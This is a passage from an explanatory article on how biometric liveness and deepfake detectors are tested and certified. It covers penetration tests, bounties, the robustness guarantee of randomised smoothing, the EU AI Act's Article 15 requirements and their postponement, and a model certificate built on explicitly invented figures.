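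An open-ended penetration test gives the testers the same freedom as red teaming. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes one in which the security firm Citadelo spent 16 days trying to inject false video into Innovatrics' software, after a customer asked for independent proof. Citadelo had no access to the source code or internal documents, and the companies say that every attempt failed. The result covers only one team's attempts over that period, without help from insiders. Giving the testers the source code would make the test harder to pass and a pass more informative.

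A bounty, a standing reward for anyone who defeats the product, draws on more people and has no closing date. But an unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret, because it may be that hundreds of skilled people tried or that nobody did. Someone who could use a successful attack to empty many bank accounts might also earn more by keeping it secret, unless the reward is very large. Vendors could make bounties more informative by publishing the number of serious attempts and letting an outside referee judge the claims.

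### A guarantee for small changes

For one narrow class of attacks, mathematics can replace the list. Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, guarantees that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter a model's answer. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
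2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Return the most common answer.

Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is the value below which 99% of the distribution lies, about 2.33. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all its colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

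The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noise. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, most of the noisy copies he could produce are also ones the original could have produced, so the vote cannot change much. For a detector with two possible answers, the leading answer's share after a change δ is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. A change of size 0.3 can lower the leading share from 99% to 87% at worst. A change of size 0.58 could lower it to 50%, so the guarantee covers only smaller changes.

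A radius of 0.58 is a very small change to a picture. Spread evenly over the 37,632 values of a 112 × 112 colour image, it changes each value by 0.58/√37,632, or 0.003, which is about three quarters of one grey level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The hard-to-see attacks described earlier could change every value by 8 levels, for a total size of about 6.1, more than ten times the radius.

The guarantee requires the model to work on very grainy copies, since noise of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, and this noise may erase the faint traces that many forensic detectors use. More noise gives a larger radius only if p₁ stays nearly as high. In practice, p₁ also has to be estimated. To show with 99.9% confidence that it is at least 0.99, the system needs about 690 noisy copies that all give the same answer.

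Masks fall outside the guarantee because they change the picture far too much. For the guarantee to apply, even a sticker covering 5% of the face would have to stay within about 3 grey levels of the skin beneath it, on average, which would make it practically invisible.

With a deepfake, the size of the change doesn't matter. The guarantee is that a picture's close neighbours will get the same answer as the picture, whether or not that answer is right. If a smoothed detector accepts a deepfake as genuine, the guarantee means only that it will accept nearly identical deepfakes too.

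Randomised smoothing does, however, cover every possible change within its radius, including changes from attack methods that nobody has invented yet, which no laboratory test can do. A certificate could usefully include the radius if it also gives the equivalent in grey levels, since few buyers will know what a radius of 0.58 means.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also withstand attempts by outsiders to change its use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Computed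 perturbations and the backdoors in Le Roux and colleagues' study are both attacks of these kinds.

The article sets no error rate, list of attacks or number of attempts. Under it, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Much will therefore depend on technical standards. A single passed test is also a poor way to show compliance with a duty that lasts for a product's whole life.

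The Act's high-risk list leaves out many products in this field. It includes systems that identify people remotely, such as those police use to search faces in a crowd, and systems that help police judge the reliability of evidence, which could cover a deepfake detector. The biometric entry excludes systems that only verify that someone is who he claims to be, such as a phone's face unlock or a bank's selfie check.

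These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Wording a certificate

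A certificate can be honest and still useful if it claims only what the laboratory found, and tells the buyer when to stop relying on it. It should say who paid and whether the same version had failed before, since otherwise a reader cannot allow for selective publication. Here is how one might read for the bank's app, with invented figures and 95% upper bounds:

> This certificate covers version 5.2 of the app, with the attack detector rejecting at 0.50 and the matcher accepting at 70, on two named phone models, in office light and in dim light. Ten volunteers acted as victims. The app accepted 11 of 240 screen replays (4.6%, upper bound 7.5%), 3 of 240 paper masks (1.3%, upper bound 3.2%) and none of 240 printed photographs (upper bound 1.2%). The bounds assume independent attempts and apply only to these attack species. The app refused 9 of 300 ordinary users, who made one attempt each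 (3%, upper bound 5.2%). Two testers spent 20 person-days in September 2026, five of them on attacks of their own choice. They had no source code, and the developer did not know the attacks in advance. The test did not cover injected video, silicone masks, perturbations computed against the app's models, or tampering with models or training data. The vendor paid for the test. Version 5.2 failed an earlier test in June 2026, before the vendor changed the detector's threshold. This certificate expires on 30 September 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the detector, the matcher, either threshold or the way the app captures pictures, or if the laboratory confirms a new attack that works against this version.
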